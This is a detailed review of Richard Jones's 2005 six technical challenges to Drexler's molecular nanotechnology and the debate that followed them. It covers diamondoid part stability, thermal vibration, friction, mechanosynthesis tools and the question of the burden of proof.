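# Richard Jones's "Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology" and the replies to it

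## What Jones argued and whom he was answering

Molecular nanotechnology (MNT) is a proposed way of making things in which rigid, molecule-sized machines join molecules together one bond at a time, following a design that specifies the position of every atom. Supporters also call it molecular manufacturing. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler sketched the idea in a 1981 paper, popularized it in *Engines of Creation* (1986), and set out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book that grew out of his doctoral thesis. In December 2005, when nobody had yet built such a machine, the British physicist Richard Jones posted a list of six technical problems with the proposal on his blog, *Soft Machines*. The list is still of interest, partly because some AI takeover scenarios rely on such machines.

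### What Drexler proposed

*Nanosystems* describes familiar machine parts, such as gears, bearings, shafts, conveyor belts and positioning arms, that are a few nanometres across and have every atom in an assigned place. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, the length of six or seven carbon–carbon bonds. Drexler would make the parts from diamondoid, a family of stiff, strongly bonded materials resembling diamond. Stiffness matters because everything above absolute zero jiggles, and a stiff part moves less. This thermal noise is negligible in a car engine, but it is a noticeable fraction of the size of a part a few nanometres wide.

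Drexler calls the building process mechanosynthesis. An arm carries a reactive cluster of atoms to a chosen site on the workpiece, holds it there until a bond forms, then withdraws and fetches more. Critics sometimes objected that no tool can pick up a single atom. Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), a group that studied the consequences of MNT, called this a straw man. He said the proposal is to transfer groups of atoms between molecules, which happens all the time in nature.

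Stray molecules would react with the tips and foul the machinery, so the work has to happen in a sealed interior where every molecule is of a known kind and under control. Drexler called this a eutactic environment. At a public debate (transcript in Scott, Jones and Moriarty 2005, *Nanotechnology Perceptions*), David Forrest, president of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, explained how molecules would get in. They would enter through a sorting rotor, a wheel with pockets that each bind one kind of molecule. On the outer side, molecules drift in solution until one of the right kind snaps into a pocket. The wheel then turns and passes it to a conveyor inside, which holds it in a fixed orientation. Molecules that do not fit stay out. Forrest added that things still vibrate inside, and that designers have to allow for it.

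Forrest said that the machines would have to work together in numbers tending towards 10²³ to make objects large enough to hold, so they would first have to make a great many copies of themselves. The big economic claims come from this self-copying. J. Storrs Hall, chief scientist of the software company Nanorex, told the same audience that a whole set of economic assumptions fails once a factory can copy itself in less than a day. Philip Moriarty, a Nottingham physicist who organised the debate, wrote in his introduction to the transcript for the same journal that the end point, a factory able to make virtually any product, was perhaps the most controversial part of the scheme (Moriarty 2005).

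### What cells prove

Drexler's best argument was that nanoscale machines already exist. Cells contain motors, pumps and ribosomes, which assemble proteins to order. He reasoned that if evolution produced these by accident from soft materials, engineers ought to do better with diamond. Richard Jones, an experimental polymer physicist then at the University of Sheffield (*Blog life*, *Physics World*, 2007), agreed that cells contain such machines but rejected the conclusion about diamond in *The future of nanotechnology* (*Physics World*, 2004).

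The article describes three ways in which a small machine in water differs from a large one. Viscosity overwhelms inertia, surfaces stick together, and molecules constantly bombard the machine, causing Brownian motion. Inertia carries a ship a long way after its engines stop, but by a rough calculation, a sphere 200 nanometres across, as dense as water and moving through it at a millimetre per second, stops in about two billionths of a second, after coasting roughly a hundredth of the width of an atom.

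At the debate Jones expressed the contrast in two equations. Ordinary machinery obeys Newton's law, *F* = *ma*, so a part accelerates when pushed. For a protein in a cell the useful law is closer to *F* = *γv* + *ξ*, which has no mass term; *γ* is a friction coefficient, *v* the velocity and *ξ* a constantly changing random force. In Jones's account, biology exploits these conditions. Sticky surfaces and constant shaking produce self-assembly, in which molecules come together in different combinations until matching parts hold. Muscle works because its molecules are floppy enough for collisions with the surrounding water to change their shape. ATP synthase, the rotating enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, converts energy with an efficiency above 95 per cent.

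Jones gave another example in a post about his laboratory's work, on the same page as *An open debate about radical nanotechnology*. A petrol engine shrunk to the nanoscale would fail because the time a hot body takes to cool falls with the square of its size, so the heat would escape before the gas could push the piston. Drexler never proposed a nanoscale petrol engine (the motor in *Nanosystems* is electrostatic), so the example is not a direct argument against him. It does show why a familiar design can fail when shrunk, however well it is made.

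Jones calls the approach that copies the cell "soft" nanotechnology. The "hard" alternative starts from mechanical engineering and scales it down. According to notes of a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2014), Jones remained more optimistic about soft routes, such as building with DNA, than about hard ones.

### From the nanosubmarine to Nottingham

The *Physics World* article carried a picture of a robot submarine clearing a blocked vein, and Jones used it to show what goes wrong when people shrink familiar machines. Drexler objected, first by e-mail and then in a letter to the magazine. Jones posted the letter and his reply on the blog as *The future of nanotechnology; Drexler and Jones exchange letters*. Drexler complained that Jones had criticised an artist's fantasy with no basis in Drexler's work and had ignored the physical analysis. He compared a molecular engineer who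 neglected thermal motion and surface forces to an aircraft designer who forgot about air and gravity. Chapters 3, 5 and 10 of *Nanosystems* dealt with these forces and thermal motion, but Jones had cited only Drexler's popular book.

Jones conceded part of this. He wrote that Drexler's own views were considerably more sophisticated than the picture, and that no reader of *Nanosystems* could think Drexler unaware of the problems. They still disagreed about method. Drexler engineers around noise and stickiness, whereas cells put them to use. Both men thought the soft approach deserved priority in the short term, but they differed over where it would lead, and Jones said that experiment would decide.

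Drexler had the stronger case on one detail. In a post about the e-mail, Jones replied that his remark about surfaces seizing up concerned conventional silicon devices, not MNT. That is true of the sentence Drexler had picked out, but Jones makes much the same point about Drexler's rigid machines later in the article, without mentioning the chapter on friction. Jones's other reply was stronger. Drexler had complained that nobody can call biology optimal, because machines that work without water were never an option for it. Jones answered that "optimal" means something only for a given environment, and allowed that MNT might work in ultra-high vacuum at 3 degrees above absolute zero. A reader called Hal pointed out that Drexler's analysis was for room temperature, and that the interesting case was a machine dry inside and wet outside. Jones thought the boundary between the two would be the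 problem, and it later became the fifth challenge.

*Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* sets out the position Jones had settled on by the end of 2004. He found no obvious errors in Drexler's book *Nanosystems*, and its proposals did not obviously break physical laws. But some of Drexler's estimates, though plausible and made with the best tools of the time, now needed revising, and many vital components were still "black boxes", with a stated function but no worked-out design. Jones concluded that MNT would be very much harder to achieve than its proponents believed. CRN had called a working fabricator within a decade plausible, which Jones thought highly implausible even if all the science had been ready. He was arguing in large part with such proponents. In an interview some years later, which the Foresight Institute quoted in *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology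 use?*, he described himself as both a fan and a critic of Drexler, and more exactly as a critic of many of Drexler's fans.

Phoenix replied beneath the 2004 post that molecular manufacturing depends not on one material but on covalent bonds being "digital", either made or not made, which lets engineers design predictably without the complexity of biology. Moriarty, already deep in a long correspondence with Phoenix about mechanosynthesis, asked how the chemistry could possibly not matter. Jones answered late in 2005, in the comments to *Debating the nanotechnology debate*, that nobody knows how to design at the nanoscale in either style, and that engineers only think they know how to do it with hard materials because they assume that their habits carry over. This challenges Phoenix's central claim, because the fact that a gear is easier to draw than a protein helps only if the atoms stay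 where the designer put them.

Jones and the pharmacist Saul Tendler debated Hall and Forrest at Nottingham in late August 2005, during a summer school for surface scientists. *Nanotechnology under the microscope* (2005), a notice issued beforehand, presented it as the first time key American advocates had come to Britain to argue the matter. The day after the debate, Jones wrote in *Nanotechnology debate at Nottingham* that the tone had been robust but mutually respectful.

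Hall opened by reversing Jones's argument. Cats have no wheels and fish have no propellers, he said, but bacteria do have propellers, and ATP synthase has a shaft and an electric motor. He argued that since evolution produced such machinery only at the nanoscale, physics there must favour it. Both sides were now citing the same enzyme. It proves that a machine of that size can rotate and produce torque, but it is made of flexible protein and turns in water, so it is weak evidence on whether a rigid version would run. The audience then pressed the speakers on friction, contamination, the accuracy of the simulations, and what would turn the cogs. These questions covered most of the challenges Jones later listed.

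### The six challenges

Jones opened *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* by complaining about both camps. Opponents often thought the proposals too obviously flawed to argue with, and supporters tended to answer any criticism by saying that it had all been worked out in *Nanosystems*. Jones wanted questions that somebody could begin to work on. Each of the six entries therefore has two parts, "The Problem" and "Research needed":

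1. Small, oddly shaped clusters with strained bonds may rearrange, as clean surfaces usually do (surface reconstruction), so Jones asked for quantum-chemical calculations on actual machine parts, to find out whether they are stable or at least metastable, meaning that an energy barrier keeps them in shape long enough to use.
2. Thermal noise may spoil the close fits that mechanical designs need, so he asked for simulations of fairly complex machines in which the mountings shake as well as the moving parts.
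3. Moving parts lose energy as heat, probably more than Drexler estimated, so he asked MNT researchers to apply the previous decade's work on nanoscale friction and to simulate simple driven mechanisms.
4. *Nanosystems* gives only the outline of the motor on which claims of enormous power rest, so he asked for a design complete to the last atom, and a test of it.
5. The clean interior has to exchange molecules with a dirty world, so he asked for a molecular design of a rigid valve or pump that admits one chosen molecule and excludes oxygen and water completely.
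6. Nobody had shown how to get from present technology to MNT, so he asked its supporters to work with experts in scanning probe microscopes, instruments whose atomically sharp tips can image and sometimes move single atoms, and to produce a concrete plan for any transition from soft machinery to hard.

Only the sixth challenge clearly requires new laboratory work. Jones would have preferred experiments throughout, and said that simulation had dominated the field for too long, but most of what he asked for needed computers and a few specialists. In the comments, he said the list was what he would write if he had to referee a $50 million proposal for an MNT development programme. He would recommend rejecting the proposal, suggest about $2 million for these preliminary studies, and ask the applicants to come back in two years.

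### The replies, and the burden of proof

Neither Drexler nor Phoenix appears to have published a direct reply to the post. Their main answers to Jones came earlier, in Drexler's letter and in Phoenix's comments and rebuttals of 2004 and 2005. Those answers cover some of the same ground as the six challenges, but any account that pairs them does so after the fact. In the comments on his post, Jones agreed with a reader that it was disappointing to hear nothing from CRN or from Nanodot, the blog of the Foresight Institute, which was founded to promote Drexler's ideas. Some months later he quoted Phoenix's statement on CRN's site that it was "unproductive" to go on talking to him, which Jones took as arrogance. Many of their exchanges were private, as Jones told another commenter, so outsiders cannot judge who had cause to stop. Foresight returned to the subject in about 2014, when James Lewis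 wrote on Nanodot that the issues Jones raised "remain largely unanswered".

The silence reflected a disagreement about who had the burden of proof. At Nottingham, Hall said that work on MNT had met nothing like a showstopper. Moriarty could not reconcile this with the fact that nobody had yet carried out a single step of mechanosynthesis as *Nanosystems* describes it. Hall replied that a showstopper means knowing that something cannot be done, not just lacking knowledge that it can. Peter Feibelman said from the floor, "The problem is that there are no showstarters." (Jones later credited the line to another physicist, Laurence Eaves, but the transcript attributes it to Feibelman.) Hall's definition is logically sound, but it makes "no showstoppers" a weak claim, because the claim is true of any plan that nobody has examined closely enough to refute.

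The argument continued in the comments under the post. Hal, who said he was undecided, thought the burden of proof lay with the people making such large claims, but also that Jones had no right to conclude that MNT probably would not work. Brian Wang, MNT's most persistent defender there, accepted that burden but said supporters could not meet it with volunteers working in their spare time. Jones replied that DNA nanotechnology had no grand programme either, and its leaders complained about funding, yet he had spent the morning sifting through more than 500 papers that cited a single 1998 article. He said scientists had judged the early results promising and found money where they could. Wang said that DNA was easier to work with and that genome research had already paid for the tools. That is a fair point about DNA, but as Jones answered, thousands of scanning probe microscopes were also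 in use by then.

Wang also accused Jones of moving the goalposts. Researchers including Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle had just published extensive quantum-chemical calculations on placing pairs of carbon atoms on diamond. Jones had asked for such methods, but he still said that the first challenge stood. The text of his post supports him on this point, because the first challenge concerns the stability of finished machine parts and the new work was about a step in making them.

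The closest thing to a full answer came from Michael Vassar, later president of the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Another commenter posted it for him, and it takes the challenges in order. Vassar thought that Freitas had gone a long way towards meeting the first. He would be very surprised if noise or friction proved fatal, but much less surprised if some of the exact designs in *Nanosystems* failed. He said that other motors were possible and that MNT could do without one. In his view, Jones assumed without reason in the fifth challenge that only biology can have workable inlets and outlets, and in the sixth was effectively saying that what nobody has done probably cannot be done. His paraphrase of the sixth is unfair, since Jones had asked for a plan because he could not judge feasibility without one. Vassar took these last two challenges as evidence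 that Jones was not neutral. Jones cheerfully agreed, and said that he aimed to be fair instead.

Vassar made a concession that supporters seldom made. He wrote that anyone who sees MNT as nearly certain is probably committing a conjunction fallacy, overrating the chance that many separate things will all go right. If each of the six problems had a nine in ten chance of being solvable, and those chances were independent, there would be only about a 53 per cent chance that all six were solvable. The chances are not really independent, since a material stiff and stable enough to settle the first two problems would also make the motor easier to build, which raises the figure.

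## Whether the parts would keep their shape

Jones's first two challenges are ways a machine part could lose its designed shape. The first is that its atoms might settle into a different pattern of bonds. The second is that the bonds might hold, but the whole part might shake too much to mesh with the parts around it.

### Why small diamonds rearrange

Every carbon atom inside a diamond bonds to four neighbours. An atom on a freshly cut surface has lost one or two of them, which leaves it with unpaired electrons, called dangling bonds, that react readily with whatever comes near. Surface atoms can often lower their energy by shifting and bonding to each other. This makes little difference to a large crystal because so few of its atoms are at the surface, about one in twenty million in a cube a centimetre across. A cube 2 nanometres across has about 1,400 atoms, and roughly one in four is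 in the outermost layer.

MNT designers drew their gears and bearings with software that treats a structure as stable if each atom has the right number of bonds and no bond is too distorted. Jones objected that this rule very rarely predicts the real structure of a clean surface. Many of the parts also have strained bonds, which store energy that a rearrangement could release. As a warning, he cited small diamond clusters whose stable form has a coat of graphite-like carbon.

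The warning is sound for bare diamond. Latham, Jones and Briddon (1994) (this Jones is an Exeter physicist, not Richard Jones) calculated the behaviour of a bare diamond-like cluster of 100 carbon atoms. It collapsed spontaneously into a 20-atom core inside an 80-atom cage, which reduced the number of dangling bonds from 60 to 20. How much bare diamond changes also depends on its shape. Crystallographers label the faces of a crystal by the direction of the cut. In the calculations in *Carbon on the nanoscale* (2020), bare nanodiamonds with mainly (100) faces grew cage-like caps at their corners, while those with mainly (110) faces changed least.

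Real particles look similar. The particles studied in *Nuclear Magnetic Resonance Study of Ultrananocrystalline Diamonds* had a diamond core partly covered by a cage-like shell, and hydrogen and oxygen groups covered the rest. In *Investigation of relaxation of nanodiamond surface in real and reciprocal spaces*, Palosz, Pantea and colleagues heated 5-nanometre grains in a vacuum and found that their outer layer of non-diamond carbon lasted up to 1,000 °C before turning graphitic. But these were powders, and nobody had assembled the grains to a design.

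Hydrogen helps diamond keep its structure, because each hydrogen atom ties up one dangling bond. It stabilised the cluster that Latham and colleagues studied, and in *Carbon on the nanoscale* a full covering of hydrogen kept the diamond structure almost unchanged. Drexler had already proposed hydrogen-covered diamond, so the graphite-coated clusters are weaker evidence against his finished parts than they first appear. Doubt remains about strained parts, and about parts under construction when a tool has removed some hydrogen to make room for carbon.

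### How long a part would last

A part can be useful without being in its lowest-energy state. Diamond has more energy than graphite at ordinary pressure, yet it lasts. Hydrogen-covered nanodiamond may likewise have slightly more energy than the bare kind, but according to *Stability of Nanodiamond* it is metastable below the temperature at which the hydrogen comes off. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) put that temperature at about 1,275 K for polished surfaces in a perfect vacuum.

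What matters, then, is how quickly a metastable part fails. The usual estimate is

rate = *ν* exp(−*E*/*kT*)

where *ν* is the number of times a second that the atoms "try" to rearrange, *E* is the energy barrier in the way, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature (300 K) *kT* is about 0.026 electronvolts (eV). Suppose, purely for illustration, that a site makes 10¹³ attempts a second against a barrier of 1.5 eV. One such site fails in about 50,000 years on average. In a machine with a billion of them, the first fails in under half an hour.

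Because the barrier is in the exponent, small changes to it greatly change the time to failure. If it were 2 eV, the first failure among a billion sites would come after more than 12,000 years. Strain lowers the barrier. In an exchange with Phoenix on Soft Machines, Jones put the strain energies in a tightly fitting bearing at tens of kilojoules per mole. He added that a barrier is only a fraction of the bond energy, since a new bond can start to form before the old one has fully broken. If strain took 30 kilojoules per mole (0.3 eV) off the 1.5 eV barrier, a single site would last less than four months, and the first of a billion would fail in about a hundredth of a second.

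Ordinary diamond does not face this danger. Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's estimate that an unstressed carbon–carbon bond, with a strength of about 3.5 eV, would last some 10¹² seconds at 700 K, or around 30,000 years. (They also quote 10⁸⁵ seconds at 300 K. The formula gives a figure closer to 10⁴⁵, but both are far longer than the age of the universe.) A gear's stability depends on the energy barrier at its weakest site, which nobody can determine from a drawing.

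In his reply under Jones's post, Vassar was mainly unsure about the energy released whenever a tool adds a molecule, which spreads through the part as vibration. Forming one carbon–carbon bond can release more than a hundred times *kT* where the structure is least finished. Vassar had an idea for getting rid of this energy, though he said the consensus was that nobody would need it. Friction would also add heat.

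### "Matter is not digital"

Phoenix had a more general reason for expecting atoms to stay where a machine put them, which came out in an argument early in 2005. Drexler had compared general-purpose manufacturing to general-purpose computing. Jones replied that one computer can handle spreadsheets, music and films because all of them reduce to ones and zeros. He doubted that materials reduce to anything so simple, and ended his post with "Matter is not digital." In the Foresight Institute's *Debate with "Soft Machines" continues*, Christine Peterson answered that atoms are discrete, and that this is close enough to digital for engineering purposes.

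According to Phoenix, the force between two atoms changes sharply as they approach, so they "snap" into position. An atom that arrives slightly off target therefore forms the same bond as one that arrives exactly on target, much as a transistor turns a slightly wrong voltage back into a clean one or zero. A machine could then make products as precise as itself, and copies of copies would not get steadily worse.

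Jones answered in Soft Machines' *Quotations for the week* that the bonds in a solid, unlike the transistors in a microprocessor, are not all the same. Even in pure carbon, an atom at a step or an edge behaves differently from one on a flat face. An operation that works in one place may fail in another, so a simple set of instructions turns into a "babel" of operations, each of which somebody has to perfect. He also noted that the snapping argument works only for covalent solids, so it does not cover metals, salts or plastics. Peterson, in the Foresight Institute's *MNT-Soft Machines debate continues*, agreed that this sounded very difficult ("But what a fun challenge!") but did not see that it ruled anything out in principle.

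Phoenix was right that bonding erases small errors of position. But atoms settle into whatever low-energy arrangement is within reach, which need not be the one in the design, as happens when a surface reconstructs. Jones probably overstated his case on the number of operations. Moriarty, who was at least as sceptical, told a reader that he did not regard every addition to a diamond lattice as a completely distinct process, though he thought adding a single carbon atom would take a radically different tool from adding a pair.

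### The Moriarty–Phoenix letters

Moriarty had been arguing with Phoenix about the chemistry since late 2004. They began with a scheme by Freitas, later set out in *How To Make a Nanodiamond*, for making the first tool. This tool is a molecule that holds a pair of carbon atoms, called a dimer, ready to place on a diamond surface. The molecule is far too small to grip, so Freitas suggested standing it tip-down on a surface and growing a diamond crystal around it to serve as a handle. The crystal would be grown by chemical vapour deposition, in which carbon from a gas settles as a solid.

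Moriarty worked with scanning probe microscopes and knew how crystals grow on surfaces. He answered with an eight-page letter to Phoenix, and the correspondence grew to 56 pages. Jones published it without Drexler's remarks, because Drexler did not want them released.

According to Jones's summary in Soft Machines' *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, the letter's central objection was that the handle has to grow as an upside-down pyramid but very probably would not. Surface energies determine which faces a growing crystal develops. Other researchers had grown diamond from seed molecules, but never in that shape. Phoenix pointed out that Freitas had a second method, pressing a broken microscope tip onto the molecule and plucking it off. Freitas himself had called the result an inferior tool, because the position, orientation and number of the attached molecules would be "poorly controlled". Moriarty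 took that to mean errors of at least an atom's width.

He made a similar complaint about a drawing in *Nanosystems* in which two tools approach at right angles and meet within a few tenths of a nanometre to pull off one hydrogen atom. He said that even tips with a radius of 1 nanometre would get in each other's way. Hal replied, under Soft Machines' *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, that Drexler was describing a mature technology, so it didn't matter that present-day tips were blunt. Moriarty answered that surface physics would still limit the shapes of tips in thirty years' time. His point is a good reason not to draw tips in arbitrary shapes, but it does not prove that no suitable tip exists.

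Phoenix had written on CRN's site that if one of Drexler's surfaces reconstructs, "just choose a different surface." Moriarty asked whether he realised how few surfaces do not reconstruct. Hydrogen-covered diamond is one of the few. Its surface atoms keep the spacing they have inside the crystal and have no dangling bonds, so a tool can work on one site without the neighbouring ones rearranging. Under Jones's 2004 summary of his position, Moriarty said that Drexler had made a very good decision to concentrate on it. But he thought the reasons for choosing it also counted against the promise of building almost anything. Each requirement (directional covalent bonds, few dangling bonds, atoms that do not wander across the surface) excludes more of the periodic table.

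Reliability was the other problem. In Freitas and Merkle's early simulations, the tool placed its carbon pair correctly only about 20 per cent of the time. At that rate, the chance of ten correct placements in a row is about one in ten million. Trying again does not help if the failed pair has stuck in the wrong place. Phoenix agreed that the tool was not reliable enough, but hoped that a newer design of Drexler's, which would release the pair more readily, would solve the problem.

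Jones thought the scheme probably would not work in its original form, but valued it for being specific enough to criticise. The exchange left Moriarty more sceptical of MNT, but he and Freitas agreed to keep working through the science together in private.

### From carbon pairs to whole parts

In February 2006 Jingping Peng, Freitas, Merkle and three colleagues published *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III*, the calculations that Brian Wang accused Jones of brushing aside. They simulated tools containing silicon, germanium or tin as each one placed a carbon pair on diamond, and worked out the forces on the atoms from quantum mechanics at every step. According to the Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface*, the work took over 100,000 hours of processor time, and the germanium tool succeeded at both 80 K and 300 K. The team also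 proposed filling a row by placing every other pair first and then going back for the gaps, which reduces defects. (Twenty years later Cowie, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, placed carbon pairs on hydrogen-covered silicon in the laboratory.)

The simulated surface was bare (110) diamond, which the 2020 calculations found to distort only moderately. Success on this surface does not guarantee success on others. Jones pointed out that the simulation also did not show that finished parts would be stable, "let alone" the partly built structures that precede them.

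Freitas and a group at Kazan in Russia then studied stability, and he summarised one of their papers in the Foresight Institute's *Theoretical work establishes structural stability of nanoscale diamond structures*. Using nearly 1.5 million processor-hours, they found that cuboids and octahedra up to 2 nanometres across, with about 900 to 1,800 atoms, stayed diamond when fully covered in hydrogen. Without hydrogen, the octahedra and the smallest cuboids rearranged. The most useful result for half-built parts was that one could remove at least three neighbouring hydrogen atoms even from the (111) face, the one most likely to turn into graphite, without disturbing the lattice underneath.

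In a follow-up study, *Structural stability of clean and passivated nanodiamonds*, Tarasov, Izotova and colleagues (2012) examined the features Jones had worried about. They used another 2.3 million processor-hours on particles with ledges, steps and corners, and found that hydrogen-covered ones 1 to 2 nanometres across with various kinds of ledge kept their diamond bonding. That answers only part of the objection, because a stable ledge can still need a different operation to build on it. The particles were also simple blocks, without the strained rings of a bearing, and finding that a structure is stable does not give the height of the lowest energy barrier to leaving it. In *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008), a reply to a later article by Jones, Freitas and Merkle called several of the problems he raised "well-known research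 challenges, not showstoppers". The calculations support them for plain hydrogen-covered blocks but do not settle the matter for a strained gear.

### How much the parts would shake

A part whose bonds never break still moves. Treat it as a weight on a spring. Heat gives the spring an average energy of ½*kT*, so the typical (root-mean-square) displacement in one direction is

*x* = √(*kT*/*κ*)

where *κ* is the stiffness. The table compares this with a carbon–carbon bond, which is 0.154 nanometres long. The last column shows how often the part would be more than half a bond length from where it should be.

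| Stiffness | Typical displacement at 300 K | More than half a bond length off |
|---|---|---|
| 10 N/m | 0.020 nm | about 1 time in 6,500 |
| 5 N/m | 0.029 nm | about 1 time in 130 |
| 1 N/m | 0.064 nm | nearly 1 time in 4 |

The middle row reflects Jones's complaint about simulations by the company Nanorex, in which the parts wobbled visibly even though the software held them at fixed points. In a real machine the mountings would wobble too. Two springs joined end to end are softer than either one alone (1/*κ* = 1/*κ*₁ + 1/*κ*₂), so a 10 N/m part on a 10 N/m mounting has a combined stiffness of 5 N/m. The typical displacement grows by about 40 per cent, and the large errors become some fifty times more common. Jones was right that simulating the mountings as fixed can hide a serious problem.

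Making every part from diamond does not guarantee that the parts will keep their shape, because stiffness depends on a part's dimensions as well as its material. By the standard formula for a beam fixed at one end, a square diamond rod 10 nanometres long and 1 nanometre thick has a sideways stiffness of about 0.25 N/m, and thermal motion moves its tip by about 0.13 nanometres, nearly a bond length. Doubling the thickness makes the rod sixteen times stiffer and reduces the movement to about 0.03 nanometres. An arm 100 nanometres long has to be about 14 nanometres thick to reach 10 N/m, even before allowing for any joints.

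Drexler had done this kind of calculation in *Nanosystems* for a robot arm, and found that the uncertainty at its tip could be less than the diameter of an atom. Jones accepted the method, and the result as far as it went, but called it a necessary condition that might not be sufficient. The table supports him, since an arm with a stiffness of 1 N/m would also pass that test but would be badly out of place nearly a quarter of the time. Jones also complained that an arm has no interlocking parts and is "absurdly simple" beside something like a car engine. Phoenix replied that Drexler and Merkle had always designed for stiffness, and that one can calculate a safe thickness for a strut without simulating every atom, which is plainly true for a single strut.

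Jones and Phoenix disagreed more about fit. Jones said that his department's workshop could easily cut a one-inch piece to within a ten-thousandth of an inch. The same proportion of a 10-nanometre part is 0.001 nanometres, and keeping thermal movement that small at room temperature takes a stiffness of about 4,000 N/m. A solid diamond cube of that size is stiff enough when squeezed from end to end, but a thin rod or ring is not. Phoenix called the figure a red herring, because atomic surfaces give a little and an outer ring can stretch around an inner one that is slightly too big. From Drexler's graphs he worked out that the gap in a bearing could vary by 0.06 nanometres without making the bearing much harder to turn. That is three times the typical thermal displacement at a stiffness of 10 N/m, so his estimate left some margin. Jones replied that the forces rise almost exponentially once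 the fit gets tight, and that only proper simulations could show what happened then.

Vassar answered the second challenge by proposing to run the machines cold, or to use other rigid molecules where diamond was unsuitable. He added that diamond lattices of dozens or hundreds of carbon atoms are known to be stable at room temperature and far above it. Their stability is evidence mainly about whether the bonds hold, rather than how much the parts wobble. Cooling prevents rearrangement much better than it reduces wobble. At 80 K, the 1.5 eV barrier from the earlier example is practically impassable, but the wobble of a 10 N/m part only halves, to about 0.01 nanometres.

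When a reader asked whether a simulated gearbox inside a 100-nanometre cube would change his mind, Jones said it was just the sort of thing he wanted, and suggested finding out how small a watch escapement could be made. Phoenix thought a simulation of Drexler and Merkle's planetary gear already showed it working at reasonable speeds and room temperature. Jones countered that, according to the Foresight Institute's website, a group at Caltech had run the gear at something like a thousand times its designed speed to save computer time, "with predictable results." Yet Freitas and Merkle cited gear and pump simulations from Caltech and NASA as evidence that such devices would work well even far above their designed speeds. If the gear failed at a thousand times its designed speed, that is weak evidence about how it would run at the designed speed, and Foresight was backing a new project by Hall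 to find out.

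## Friction, power and keeping the interior clean

Jones's third challenge concerns the heat that moving parts generate, which is why speed mattered in the argument over the planetary gear. His fourth concerns the motor that would drive such machinery, and his fifth the inlet that would feed it.

### How sliding turns into heat

In everyday machines, friction usually means rough surfaces scraping and wearing. Jones questioned how useful that idea was for parts only a few nanometres across. He preferred to ask how energy leaks from the motion the designer wants, such as the turning of a shaft, into the random vibrations that make up heat. If bonds behaved as perfect springs, these motions would not exchange energy. Real bonds do so only when they stretch very little, and beyond that the motions exchange energy.

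Singer (1994), in *Friction and energy dissipation at the atomic scale*, describes a simple model of how sliding surfaces lose energy. An atom hangs by a spring from one surface while a row of atoms on the other surface slides past it. If the atoms interact weakly, the passing row pushes the hanging atom back and forth, the spring returns all the energy it absorbed, and there is no friction. If they interact strongly, the hanging atom sticks, stretches its spring, and then snaps to a new position. The energy stored in the spring goes into vibration and is lost as heat.

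### Drexler's figures and Harrison's

Drexler argued in chapter 10 of *Nanosystems*, according to Jones's account of the 2004 e-mail, that atomically smooth diamond surfaces should slide over each other very easily. Jones agreed that friction on clean diamond would be low by ordinary standards, especially where the two crystals do not line up. But he said Drexler's estimates were much too low wherever they could be compared directly with simulations, citing a 1992 study by Judith Harrison and colleagues.

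Harrison's group simulated two hydrogen-covered diamond surfaces sliding at 50 or 100 metres a second, under pressures of up to 20 gigapascals (about 200,000 atmospheres). Singer gives the results as friction coefficients (friction force divided by load). When the hydrogen atoms met head-on, the coefficient was close to zero under the lightest loads and levelled off at 0.4 under heavy ones. It was about ten times lower when the surfaces slid in a direction that let the atoms zigzag past each other.

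The figures on Drexler's side take a different form, a drag that grows with speed. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, a book that draws heavily on *Nanosystems*, used a rule equivalent to

heat per second = *k* × area × speed²

with *k* = 400 kilograms per square metre per second. At 100 metres a second, this makes the drag on each square metre 40,000 newtons. In Harrison's head-on case at room temperature and 3 gigapascals, the coefficient was 0.15, which makes the friction 450 million newtons per square metre, about 11,000 times as much. Experiments with coated microscope tips on diamond have given 100 to 500 million, so the simulated figure is not a freak.

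Jones was right that the gap is very large, but the two cases are not equivalent. Harrison's two surfaces were mirror images, so all the atoms along the contact lined up with their counterparts at the same time. Singer cites calculations in which matching lattices raise friction by many orders of magnitude. According to Freitas and Merkle, Drexler had been working since 1987 on avoiding this by choosing a bearing's symmetry so that the forces on different atoms largely cancel.

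A simulated bearing is a fairer test. Hogg, Moses and Allis (2017), in *Evaluating the friction of rotary joints in molecular machines*, simulated one carbon nanotube turning inside another at room temperature. Spreading the drag they found over the inner tube's surface gives a *k* of about 430, almost the same as Freitas's figure. They also simulated a diamond-like rotor hung between two single bonds, with no sliding surfaces, and its drag was 120 times lower. The close match for the nanotubes may be partly luck, because Cook (2011), in *Carbon Nanotube Bearings in Theory and Practice*, found that published friction estimates for such bearings differed by up to eight orders of magnitude.

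Superlubricity is nearly frictionless sliding between mismatched surfaces. In *Low-Friction Nanoscale Linear Bearing Realized from Multiwall Carbon Nanotubes*, Cumings and Zettl (2000) repeatedly pulled the inner tubes out of nested nanotubes under an electron microscope, let them slide back, and saw no atomic-scale wear. Phoenix cited superlubricity in *Molecular Manufacturing Myths* as the answer to the whole friction objection.

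Freitas and Merkle cited it again in 2008, after Jones made his case to a wider audience in "Rupturing the Nanotech Rapture", an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. The magazine published only one of the responses it received, so the Foresight Institute posted Freitas and Merkle's letter, which said that superlubricity could greatly reduce friction "inside properly designed rigid nanomachinery". That depends heavily on the design, because the two surfaces of a bearing can be mismatched but the teeth of a gear have to catch. Low friction can also depend on a few atoms. When Harrison's group replaced two hydrogen atoms on one surface with methyl groups (a carbon atom with three hydrogens), friction in the easy direction rose about tenfold.

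Jones's other evidence was that micromachines carved from silicon often seize up as engineers shrink them. This evidence is weaker because, as Freitas and Merkle point out, surfaces made that way are very rough on the scale of molecules.

### What running slower can fix

If drag heating grows with the square of the speed, a machine running at half speed produces a quarter of the heat and half the product. Two such machines match the original output with half the heat. Running slower is therefore a remedy, but it means either less output or a bigger factory.

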